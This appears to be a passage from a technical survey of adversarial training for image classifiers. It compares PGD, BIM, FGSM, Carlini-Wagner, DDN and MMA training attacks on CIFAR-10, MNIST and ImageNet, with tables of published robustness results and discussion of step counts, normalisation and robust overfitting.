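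A network trained on seven-step PGD attacks kept most of its robustness against an attack 14 times as long. The same kind of network trained with FGSM kept none of its accuracy against PGD. Seven-step attacks computed on the PGD-trained network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while those computed on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%. Strong gradient masking would tend to make the attacks from the copy more effective than the direct ones.

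### Why iterative training failed on ImageNet in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced BIM, had tried iterative training a year earlier. They gave no figures, but wrote that the networks did not become robust and that their clean accuracy fell significantly. They suspected that the networks were too small.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) later trained robust networks on ImageNet with iterative attacks. They also varied several parts of the procedure one at a time, which makes their work the best guide to the earlier failure. The table compares the three set-ups. Kurakin and colleagues gave no separate settings for their iterative runs, so their column lists the settings of their other adversarial training.

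| | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues | Xie and Yuille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Network | Inception v3 | Widened residual network | ResNet-152 |
| Pictures attacked | Half of each batch, at weight 0.3 | All | All, or half |
| Budget | Random, up to 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Starting point | Clean picture (BIM) | Random | Random for 80% of pictures |

In the 2016 setup, adversarial images made up only 23% of the total weight in each batch. Many of the changes were also small, because half the random values of ε fell below about 5.

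The mixed batches could have done more direct harm through batch normalisation, which uses the mean and variance of the whole batch. Xie and Yuille found that clean and adversarial pictures produce very different means and variances. A mixed batch gives the layer blended values that suit neither well.

Xie and Yuille tested their networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack that aimed for a random wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images kept 20.9% accuracy, while one trained only on adversarial images kept 39.2%. The difference came from normalising clean and adversarial images together. When Xie and Yuille put the clean images back but gave each kind its own normalisation layers, accuracy was 38.3% with the layers for adversarial images. It was 39.0% when they instead replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its values on each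 image separately.

Mixed batches also made the number of attack steps used in training matter far more. The table shows accuracy under the random-target attack as the attacker takes more steps.

| Training batches | Training steps | Tested with 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5 | 41.5% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mixed | 10 | 56.6% | 55.1% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
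| Mixed | 30 | 56.2% | 53.0% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | 5 | 54.0% | 50.5% | 40.7% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial only | 30 | 52.5% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

With five-step attacks, training on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images produced no robustness, while training on adversarial images alone produced almost as much as 30-step training. If Kurakin and colleagues used few steps, their mixed batches alone could explain why they obtained no robustness.

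But this explanation does not fit everything Kurakin and colleagues reported. Their iterative tests took at most 20 steps. The mixed network trained with ten steps would have looked robust in a test of that length, with 55.1% accuracy, and its clean accuracy of 78.4% nearly matched an ordinary network's. The researchers saw neither the apparent robustness nor the preserved clean accuracy. The tests may explain part of the mismatch, since a random target among 1,000 classes is harder to reach than the nearest wrong class, which BIM usually finds.

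Kurakin and colleagues had tested the mixture of clean and adversarial pictures, but only with one-step training. Replacing all 32 pictures in a batch with adversarial ones, instead of 16, raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 75.4% to 75.8% at a perturbation budget of 16 and lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%. Replacing half the batch was a sensible choice on that evidence, but later results suggest that it was a poor one for iterative training.

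Their explanation that the network lacked capacity has some support. When Xie and Yuille increased the depth of their network from 152 layers to 638, using a slightly improved version of their training, accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose from 42.2% to 46.7%. Ordinary training gained very little from depth beyond 200 layers. But ResNet-152 was already large enough for substantial robustness, so iterative training on ImageNet did not require enormous models. None of these experiments repeated the training with Inception v3, so it is unclear whether that network was too small.

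The fall in clean accuracy, at least, also occurred outside the 2016 set-up. Xie and Yuille's network reached 62.3% accuracy on clean images after training only on adversarial images, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

There is weaker evidence on the effects of the starting point and of varying the budget ε between pictures. When Xie and Yuille reproduced another training method with ten-step attacks, they changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the share of random starts, which they lowered from 100% to 80%. Accuracy against a 2,000-step attack stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%. Increasing the training attack from 10 to 30 steps then raised it to 23.0%. None of these runs started every picture from its clean version, as BIM does, or drew a new ε for each picture.

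Shared normalisation combined with too few steps is therefore the best-supported explanation for the missing robustness, with capacity as a likely contributor. However, Xie and Yuille found that at a budget of 8, networks trained on mixed batches did withstand long attacks, and they cite similar results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that clean and adversarial images are more alike when budgets are smaller and pictures are simpler.

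### What further steps buy

On batches of adversarial pictures alone, Xie and Yuille's experiments show a small but steady gain from longer training attacks.

| Training steps | Step size | Clean accuracy | Tested with 10 steps | Tested with 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 67.0% | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 66.0% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 62.5% | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 1 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

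Increasing the training attack from five steps to 30 takes about five times as many gradient evaluations per update. It raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. In a test with ten attack steps, the extra training steps would have appeared slightly harmful.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* reduced the number further, to two steps of size 8 on CIFAR-10. The network kept 46.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, one point less than the network trained with seven steps of size 2, and its clean accuracy was within 0.2 points. Training took three gradient evaluations per update instead of eight. The paper infers that robustness may depend on something other than fitting strong examples, possibly small gradients. On CIFAR-10 test images, the squared length of the loss gradient averaged 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. A simpler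 explanation is that two large steps already come close enough to the plateau for training. Any network whose loss hardly rises inside the box would also be expected to have small gradients, so they could as easily result from robustness as cause it.

Both of these experiments used larger steps when they used fewer of them. With small steps, a short attack may never reach the edge of the box. Three steps of size 1 from the clean picture change no pixel value by more than 3, so training on them is in effect training with ε = 3, even if the nominal ε is larger. Comparisons that shorten the attack without enlarging its steps therefore mix the effect of a smaller perturbation with the effect of recomputing the gradient fewer times.

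In some experiments, going from five to ten steps helped much more. *TAET* (2025) trained networks on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the pictures. With five training steps, accuracy was 22.7% under PGD and 19.8% under AutoAttack. Ten steps raised these figures to 35.1% and 31.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 74.3%. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 training steps, but an epoch then took 208 seconds instead of 85, and the paper recommends ten. One of its figures looks doubtful, because the ten-step network scored 60.2% under the attack labelled CW and only 40.6% under FGSM, which is usually a much weaker attack. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) also trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with both five-step and ten-step attacks, and robust accuracy differed by 9 to 15 points between the two.

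These gaps are far larger than the 0.9 points between five and ten steps in Xie and Yuille's work. Long-tailed data may need stronger attacks because the rare classes have few images to learn from, but that cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10. Step size might explain it. A five-step recipe is therefore safe only if its steps are large enough to cross the box, and it is worth checking against a ten-step run.

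The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise found that more training steps made networks more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images. Because of this trade-off, networks trained with a weaker attack can be more accurate under small perturbations, where clean accuracy matters more. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared one-step and seven-step PGD training under the L2 norm, testing with 20 steps and ten restarts. The one-step networks were more accurate under small perturbations, and the seven-step networks under large ones.

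### Attacks that start weak or stop early

The number of steps a training attack needs changes during training. Early on, the network has little robustness and almost any attack raises its loss, so a thorough search may be unnecessary. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Until catastrophic overfitting began around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD, a more thorough search, was at most 5% higher than under FGSM.

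Cai and colleagues proposed a curriculum in 2018, in which the attack starts with few steps and gains more as the network learns to resist the current ones. Wang and colleagues followed in 2019 with a schedule based on how close the attack comes to a maximum, instead of on how many steps it takes. For an L-infinity box, their measure at a point x′ is

$$c(x')=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-g^{\top}(x'-x)$$

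where g is the loss gradient at x′ and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its entries. The first term is the most that a linear loss with this gradient could gain by moving from the centre of the box, and the second is what the attack has gained already. The measure is zero if every pixel value has moved as far as it can in the direction its gradient favours. It is also zero if the gradient is zero. For example, with two pixels, ε = 8 and g = (0.5, −0.25), a change of (8, −4) gives 6 − 5 = 1, and a change of (8, −8) gives 0. Training begins with a loose limit on c and tightens it over time, so each attack stops once its result is good enough for that stage.

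In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) used one-step training for the first 70 epochs, with a budget of 4/255 and a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting. They then switched to PGD at 8/255 for fewer than ten epochs. They compared this with using PGD throughout training, testing with a 50-step attack and ten restarts.

| Data and network | PGD throughout | One step, then PGD | Training time, PGD throughout | Training time, one step, then PGD |
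|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 53.1% | 166 min | 41 min |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 54.1% | 55.1% | 998 min | 238 min |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 26.6% | 28.9% | 1,014 min | 257 min |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.6% | 21.8% | 2,100 min | 592 min |

The graded schedule was at least as robust in every case and took about a quarter of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference of 0.2 points is about as large as the variation between runs. The smaller budget at the start explains only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues changed the budget in the same way for PGD training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 rose from 51.7% to 52.1%, still a point below the graded schedule. They did not run AutoAttack, which in other comparisons has lowered the scores of one-step methods more than those of PGD training. The graded schedule used PGD in its final epochs, so a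 large hidden weakness is less likely.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) stopped the attack early for a different reason, which was to lose less clean accuracy. Their method ends the attack on each picture once the network misclassifies it, or a small fixed number of steps later, so the network doesn't have to fit perturbed pictures far on the wrong side of its decision boundary. This also saves computation on pictures that are easy to fool. But on those pictures the attack no longer approximates the inner maximum, since the first misclassified point inside the box can have a much lower loss than the worst one. A method like this needs to be tested with a strong attack to show whether it keeps clean accuracy without losing robustness.

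These schedules depart from the advice to train against the strongest adversary available. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a strong attack is needed mainly towards the end of training, when the network has learned to resist weak ones.

### The late decline in robustness

More steps do not prevent robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter documented in 2020. Under multi-step training, robust accuracy on test pictures typically peaks shortly after the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops, then declines while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the decline is gradual and the training attack still works.

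Robust overfitting is a gap between a network's robustness on its training pictures and on pictures it has never seen. A stronger attack searches the box around each training picture more thoroughly, but even an attack that always found the exact maximum would not close this gap. With the graded schedule of Li and colleagues, robustness on held-out pictures still declined late in training, after the switch to PGD.

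The usual remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the best weights, a form of early stopping. In the runs of Li and colleagues, the best weights always came a few epochs after a cut in the learning rate. Li and colleagues also report a finding by Rice and colleagues that almost none of the algorithmic changes then proposed for PGD training gained more than early stopping and a simple learning-rate schedule.

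If one study reports the last weights from training and another reports the best ones, that choice can change robust accuracy by more than the difference between training with five and ten attack steps. A comparison of step counts should therefore select weights the same way for every run, using images that are not used for the final score.

### Whether the random start matters

PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, and the plateau experiments suggest that this difference should matter little. If PGD reaches about the same loss from nearly any point in the box, the clean image should usually be as good a starting point as any other.

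One argument for the random start is that it varies the training examples, since each pass through the data begins the attack somewhere new. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a version of this idea. After each ten-step PGD attack, they moved every pixel value to the nearer edge of the box, so that the network trained only on corners, as it does with FGSM. Over five runs, robust accuracy averaged 50.6% with corners only and 50.5% with ordinary PGD, so training on points inside the box added nothing. They conclude that the important thing is using several steps to find a good corner. But their modified attack kept its random start, so the network still saw different corners on different passes.

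A direct comparison would train two networks using attacks with the same number and size of steps, one starting from clean pictures and the other from random points, and test both networks with the same strong attack. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, come close to the training part of this comparison. They trained seven kinds of network on sequences of measurements, using five-step BIM and five-step PGD. On their classification task, one of the networks reached 82% accuracy after BIM training and 65% after PGD training. But they tested each network only on the attack it had trained with, and BIM was also the weaker attack on networks without adversarial training, so the difference reflects the tests at least as much as the training. They also found FGSM stronger than both iterative attacks, which suggests that the iterative attacks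 had poor settings.

The random start is more clearly useful as a precaution. One-step training showed that a network can learn a distorted loss right next to each clean picture, and an attack that always starts at the clean picture follows the distorted gradient first. A random start avoids this without an extra gradient evaluation. With enough steps of a sensible size, BIM would probably train a network about as robust as PGD does, but the evidence for that is indirect, and leaving out the random start saves almost no computation.

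## Why the Carlini-Wagner attack is rarely used for training

There are two objections to training on the Carlini-Wagner attack. First, it would require too much computation, because training would repeat a search of thousands of iterations for every batch. Second, the search stops at the decision boundary, where the loss may be well below the maximum possible within the perturbation budget, and it sometimes returns a change larger than the budget. A faster algorithm could remove only the first objection. Researchers have since built minimum-distance attacks that need about 100 gradient evaluations and have trained networks on them, which shows how much of the case against the attack depends on the computation it requires.

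### The price of the search

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) timed the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They tried nine values of the constant c, with up to 10,000 iterations for each. Even with early stopping, the attack took an average of 36,009 gradient evaluations per picture, and the 1,000 pictures took 30 minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 training pictures would take about 25 hours per pass, or more than three months for 100 passes, even with the small network they used.

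The search over c is hard to skip. On MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value suits a whole batch. Adversarially trained networks often needed a higher c, so a value chosen at the start of training may be too small later.

A crude version of the attack can still work. With one fixed c, 100 iterations and tuned settings, it fooled an undefended network on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, with changes only 12% larger on average than those from the full search. It did much worse when it had to make the network choose a particular class, and on MNIST it succeeded with the hardest target class for only 31.7% of pictures.

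### What the attack's aim costs

Suppose the L-infinity budget is 8 and the nearest misclassified version of a picture is at a distance of 3. An L-infinity Carlini-Wagner search with κ = 0 ends there, where the loss is about 0.69 if the true class and one rival share nearly all the probability. PGD can use the remaining distance to move further into the rival's region, where the loss might be 3. Training on the boundary point reduces that higher loss only indirectly.

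If the nearest error is at a distance of 12 instead, the search returns a change of 12. Training on it teaches the network to resist changes that the attacker is not allowed to make, which can lower clean accuracy without any benefit within the budget. Shrinking the change to 8 would bring it within the budget, but it might not be the worst change allowed. The usual L2 version of the attack also has the mismatch of norms described earlier.

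The low loss at the boundary matters less than these figures suggest. If p is the probability of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is p − 1. Its size is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.95 at a loss of 3, so a boundary example pushes the true logit up about half as hard as an example with a loss of 3. A boundary example also lies next to a misclassified input, whereas the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may leave the prediction correct.

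### Separating direction from length

Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), is the minimum-distance attack mentioned earlier that needs no c. It controls the length of the change separately from its direction. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it works as follows.

1. Start at the clean picture with a radius of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current point, scale it to a set length, and add it to the current change.
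3. If the current point is already misclassified, reduce the radius by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
4. Rescale the new change so that its L2 length equals the radius, then clip and round the pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 100 times in all, and return the shortest change that caused an error.

The gradient sets only the direction of the change, whose length depends on the network's prediction. Scaling the gradient also avoids a problem with cross-entropy, whose gradient can be tiny when the network classifies a picture confidently and orders of magnitude larger near the boundary. The scaled step shrinks from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

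On the two-input linear classifier used earlier, the boundary is 0.158 from the input. Ignoring the limits on valid inputs, the radius first rises to 1.05, then falls by 5% a step until it drops below 0.158 at step 38. After that, it alternates between the two sides of the boundary. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, so each pair of steps tests a slightly smaller radius. At step 73, the attack finds a misclassified input at a distance of 0.1584, within 0.2% of the minimum.

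On CIFAR-10, DDN's changes after 100 steps averaged 0.150 in length, compared with 0.154 for the full Carlini-Wagner search. DDN attacked the 1,000 pictures in 4.7 seconds instead of 30 minutes. Its changes were 4% longer than Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST. On ImageNet they were shorter, although DDN needed 300 steps to succeed on every picture.

### Training on DDN examples

Rony and colleagues then trained networks on DDN examples, running 100 steps per image at every update. They projected any perturbation that exceeded the L2 budget, 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, back to that limit. When the nearest misclassified input is within the budget, the example still lies near the decision boundary.

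To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained for 200 passes on clean images and then for 30 passes on DDN examples. By the count used earlier, that comes to about 160 million gradient evaluations, which is feasible but four times as many as 100 passes of seven-step PGD training.

They compared their networks with the ones Mądry and colleagues released. They counted a picture as correctly classified only if it survived the full Carlini-Wagner attack, 1,000 steps of DDN, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest decision boundary.

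| Data | L2 limit | No adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues' network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks were also more accurate on clean pictures, by 0.5 points on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

This comparison is uneven because Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against L-infinity attacks, while the test used L2 attacks. Much of the advantage could come from training and testing in the same norm, which is also possible with PGD. Still, the results show that training on minimum-distance examples works. At an L2 limit of 1, the attacks found errors on 60% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. If the training pictures were at all similar, many of the examples used in training lay near the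 boundary, and the network still became robust.

### Maximising the distance to the boundary

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that models should train on the nearest boundary point. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial, and a picture's margin is its distance to the nearest misclassified point. They argue that training should increase this distance directly, with no fixed budget.

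For a correctly classified picture, MMA training finds the nearest boundary point and lowers the loss there. Suppose the best wrong class's score rises by 0.5 relative to the true class's for every unit of distance near the boundary. If an update lowers the wrong class's lead at the old boundary point by 0.1, the boundary moves 0.2 units further out. Ding and colleagues prove that such an update increases the margin in general, provided the nearest point is unique and the update is a suitable size. Once a picture's margin passes a threshold, training no longer aims to increase it. Misclassified pictures get ordinary training.

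An approximate search for the nearest adversarial example takes little more computation than PGD. It runs PGD with the picture's margin from the previous pass as the budget, then uses a binary search along the line from the clean picture through PGD's result to find where the prediction changes. The binary search needs only forward passes. The nearest point is approximate because PGD chooses the direction at one fixed length.

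The argument against a fixed budget concerns pictures whose margins are smaller than the budget. Suppose a picture has a margin of 2, the budget is 8, and the wrong class's lead at distance d is d − 2. The worst lead within the budget is then 6. An update that changes the lead to 5(d − 1)/7 lowers the worst lead to 5, which is an improvement under PGD training's objective. But the lead now reaches zero at a distance of 1, so the margin has halved. This conflict disappears when the budget is smaller than the margin, and training with the margin loss then raises a lower bound on the margin.

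Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images with 1,000 steps of DDN. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had L2 margins below 0.05 in a PGD-trained network, compared with 20.4% in an MMA-trained one. The PGD network was trained with a perturbation budget of 2.5, five times the usual L2 limit, so the comparison shows the problem of small margins at its worst.

Under the L-infinity norm, PGD training with a budget of 24 failed, with about 10% accuracy even on clean pictures. Growing the budget from zero over the first 50 passes fixed this, as expected from the argument about small margins. An MMA network with a threshold of 32 trained normally. The table compares this network with PGD networks at two budgets.

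| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 8 | Accuracy at budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| MMA, threshold 32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |

The MMA network was almost as accurate as the first PGD network on clean inputs and withstood larger changes better. This helps a designer who does not know how large the attacker's changes will be.

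### Both methods under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein later tested networks from both projects in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. They also tested PGD-trained networks from Mądry, Engstrom, Rice and their respective colleagues. Two of these groups supplied networks trained under the L2 norm, which allows the comparison missing from Rony and colleagues' tables.

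| Test | PGD-trained | DDN-trained | MMA-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 67.7–69.2% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 44.0–53.4% | not tested | 41.4% |
| MNIST, L-infinity limit 0.3 | 88.5% | not tested | 91.4% |

In the L2 test, the minimum-distance methods came within about three points of PGD training but did not beat it. The networks differ in size and training settings, so gaps this small are weak evidence about the attacks themselves. AutoAttack lowered the DDN network's published score by only 1.2 points and the MMA network's by 0.1, so neither score had been greatly overstated.

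The L-infinity result on CIFAR-10 is worse for MMA training. Ding and colleagues tested each picture with 320 PGD attacks, most of them prepared on other networks, and reported 47.2% accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 41.4%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The MMA network's accuracy was 50.1% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 41.7% under APGD with a rescaled margin loss aimed at each wrong class in turn. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the two figures were within half a point of each other. Some of the MMA network's resistance to cross-entropy attacks therefore did not extend to other attacks. On MNIST, MMA training kept its advantage.

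These tests used one limit per norm, whereas MMA training is meant to balance robustness across many limits. They do not show whether it remains better at larger ones.

Other changes to training have since raised L2 robustness much further than the choice between these attacks did. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports 74.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the same L2 limit, and 80.5% with extra unlabelled images. These results came from combining a ten-step fixed-budget attack with weight averaging, a much larger network and a different loss. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust networks, later listed one at 82.3%.

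Minimum-distance attacks are therefore no longer always too slow for training, although the original Carlini-Wagner search still is. Training on examples near the decision boundary does work, but on CIFAR-10 it has not given more robustness than PGD at the standard perturbation limits, so there is little reason to use a more complicated attack.

### The margin loss inside PGD

A compromise that needs less computation than the full Carlini-Wagner attack keeps PGD's budget but replaces its cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The reason for the switch is that the input change that maximizes cross-entropy does not necessarily cause a mistake. Robey and colleagues make this argument with a ten-class example, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats it.

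An identity in Ding and colleagues' paper shows where the two losses part ways. Write Z for the logits and y for the true class, and define a soft margin s that pools all the wrong classes:

$$s=\ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{Z_j}-Z_y,\qquad \text{cross-entropy}=\ln(1+e^{s})$$

Cross-entropy always rises when s rises, so the same change maximises both. Their gradients also point in the same direction, so PGD with the sign of the gradient takes identical steps with either. Cross-entropy is therefore already a smoothed margin loss. With two classes, the same change maximises cross-entropy and the margin loss. With more classes, different changes can maximise them when several wrong classes compete, as in the ten-class example.

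Gowal and colleagues tested the two losses in ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They evaluated each network's robustness first with 40-step PGD using the margin loss and then with a stronger set of attacks, which included two AutoAttack components and an attack that targets each wrong class.

| Training data | Loss in the training attack | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD | Stronger attacks |
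|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 84.9% | 53.9% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Margin | 85.1% | 54.7% | 48.8% |
| With extra pictures | Cross-entropy | 90.9% | 61.5% | 58.4% |
| With extra pictures | Margin | 90.0% | 61.5% | 55.2% |

The margin loss scored as well as cross-entropy or slightly better in the weaker test, but two to three points worse in the stronger one. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten repeats of the cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 alone had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. Gowal and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. The weaker test also used the same loss as the training attack, so the network may have learned to resist attacks that use that loss. The gap shrank when they used TRADES, a training loss that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and altered pictures. Accuracy under the stronger attacks was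 then 51.3% with the margin loss and 52.8% with cross-entropy.

Ding and colleagues ran into a related problem with the margin loss. Its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class gets the highest logit, and it is zero for the logits of all the other wrong classes. They found training with this loss unstable and switched to cross-entropy.

Some results favour the margin loss. As described earlier, models trained with Robey and colleagues' method were about as robust as those from standard training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that generating training examples with a margin loss gave a flatter loss surface, more noticeably in one-step training than in iterative training. It supports this with plots around one randomly selected test image, which are much weaker evidence than accuracy under strong attacks. Cross-entropy remains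 the safer choice for multi-step training.

For testing, unlike training, the margin loss is preferred to cross-entropy. In the AutoAttack paper, the best PGD variant reduced average accuracy across 43 L-infinity networks to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Many of those networks had defences that disrupt the cross-entropy gradient, whereas a training attack usually runs on a network without such defences.

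### Retraining on a stored set

The full Carlini-Wagner search is practical if it runs only once per picture. At the speed Rony and colleagues measured, attacking 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and storing the results would take about a day. But training on a stored set is different from adversarial training, which attacks the current model at every step.

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained a VGG16 network on 50,000 clean pictures and 50,000 made with the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, targeting the least likely class. The retrained network correctly classified 90.8% of held-out attack pictures made before retraining, close to its clean accuracy of 92.4%. But a fresh attack on the retrained network succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 100% before retraining. They found the same pattern on Tiny-ImageNet and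 with DeepFool.

They explain that the new attack uses the gradients of the retrained network. The attack's stored pictures become outdated especially fast because each lies just beyond the old boundary. In Rony and colleagues' tests, the median change that fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network had a length of about 0.13. If retraining moves the boundary out to 0.14 in the direction of such a change, the network classifies the stored picture correctly, but a change of length 0.13 in another direction may still fool it. An online attack would find such a direction at the next update.

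The 99% figure alone is weak evidence that retraining failed. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on how much it can change a picture, and it also succeeded on every picture against the robust networks that Rony and colleagues tested. Those networks differed from others in how much the pictures had to be changed, with a median change of 0.83 for the DDN-trained network on CIFAR-10. A fair test of retraining would measure how much the new attack had to change each picture.

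Thakur and colleagues had more success against universal perturbations, single patterns that make a network misclassify almost any picture they are added to. Retraining on 50,000 pictures with such patterns added reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 13%. A network can learn to ignore a fixed pattern, but the Carlini-Wagner attack computes a new change for every picture and every version of the network.

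### Where the attack is still useful

The Carlini-Wagner attack is better suited to testing than to training, because a test runs the attack once and measures how large a change is needed to cause an error. It can also find errors that other attacks miss. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with an L2 limit of 1.5, accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 69.9% under DDN, but 67.3% when Rony and colleagues took the smallest change found by any of the three attacks they ran.

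Papernot and colleagues, including Carlini, describe the Carlini-Wagner attack as powerful but "often much slower than others", and name BIM from random starting points as the most effective training attack on MNIST at the time. *Improving Resilience And Robustness In Artificial Intelligence Systems Through Adversarial Training And Verification* (Brunner, Reif and Rejzek, 2024) cites a review of 78 papers that recommends FGSM, BIM and PGD for training and Carlini-Wagner for verification, because Carlini-Wagner has a high success rate but takes a lot of computation.

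That advice is based only on how much computation an attack needs and how often it succeeds. Brunner and colleagues likewise judge attacks by the time they take per image and the share of images they fool. Neither figure measures how robust a network becomes after training on the attack. By these criteria, plain FGSM qualifies as a training attack despite the collapse it can cause, and a minimum-distance attack would also qualify if someone made it fast enough.

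## Single-step training that avoids the collapse

The best argument against preferring iterative attacks is that the collapse comes from plain FGSM rather than from single-step training in general. In the runs described earlier, one gradient was enough while the loss stayed nearly linear. If a small change to the training procedure keeps the loss nearly linear, PGD's extra steps may add little. Researchers have proposed many such changes since 2019, and the best now come within about half a point of PGD training on three standard datasets, in 33 to 40% of the time.

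### Spreading the steps over training

Shafahi and colleagues introduced free adversarial training in 2019. It uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The method repeats each batch several times, and each repeat updates the weights and moves the images one step further in the direction that raises the loss. With eight repeats per batch and an eighth as many passes through the data, it needs no more gradient evaluations than ordinary training. However, each change to an image is based on the weights from before the latest update, and the network sees the same images many times in a row.

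FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, also builds up an attack over time. It stores the change made to each picture and starts from that change in the next pass through the data (You and Lee, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, 2025). After several passes, the attack on a picture has taken several steps, although the model's weights change between steps. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures of 12,288 values each, the stored changes take up about 4.9 GB of memory in single precision. FGSM-UAP, by Pan and colleagues, avoids this storage by starting from a small number of universal perturbations.

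Free training and FGSM-PGI count as one-step methods because they take one attack step per weight update, but each step builds on earlier perturbations. Their results are evidence that iteration can take less computation, but not that it is unnecessary.

### Randomising the step

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that FGSM training can avoid the collapse if each attack starts from a random point in the box. Suppose the budget is 8 and raising a certain pixel value raises the loss. Plain FGSM always adds 8. With a random start, the attack first changes the value by a random amount between −8 and 8, then adds 8 and clips the total change to at most 8. Half of the resulting changes equal 8 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so the average is 6 rather than 8. The network therefore trains on weaker changes on average, but of many sizes.

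De Jorge and colleagues removed this weakness in 2022 with N-FGSM, which uses larger noise and does not clip the result to the budget. At its usual settings, the noise ranges from −16 to 16 and the step is again 8, so the final change lies between −8 and 24 and averages 8. Some of these changes are larger than the attacker is allowed to make, which can lower clean accuracy. In *SORA*, a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM had an accuracy of 79.1% on clean images and 44.0% under AutoAttack. Training with a random start and clipping gave 82.6% and 42.5%.

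### Penalising a bent loss

Another approach adds a term to the training loss that discourages the network from bending the loss around each picture. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign compares the gradient at the clean picture with the gradient at a nearby random point and penalises

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)$$

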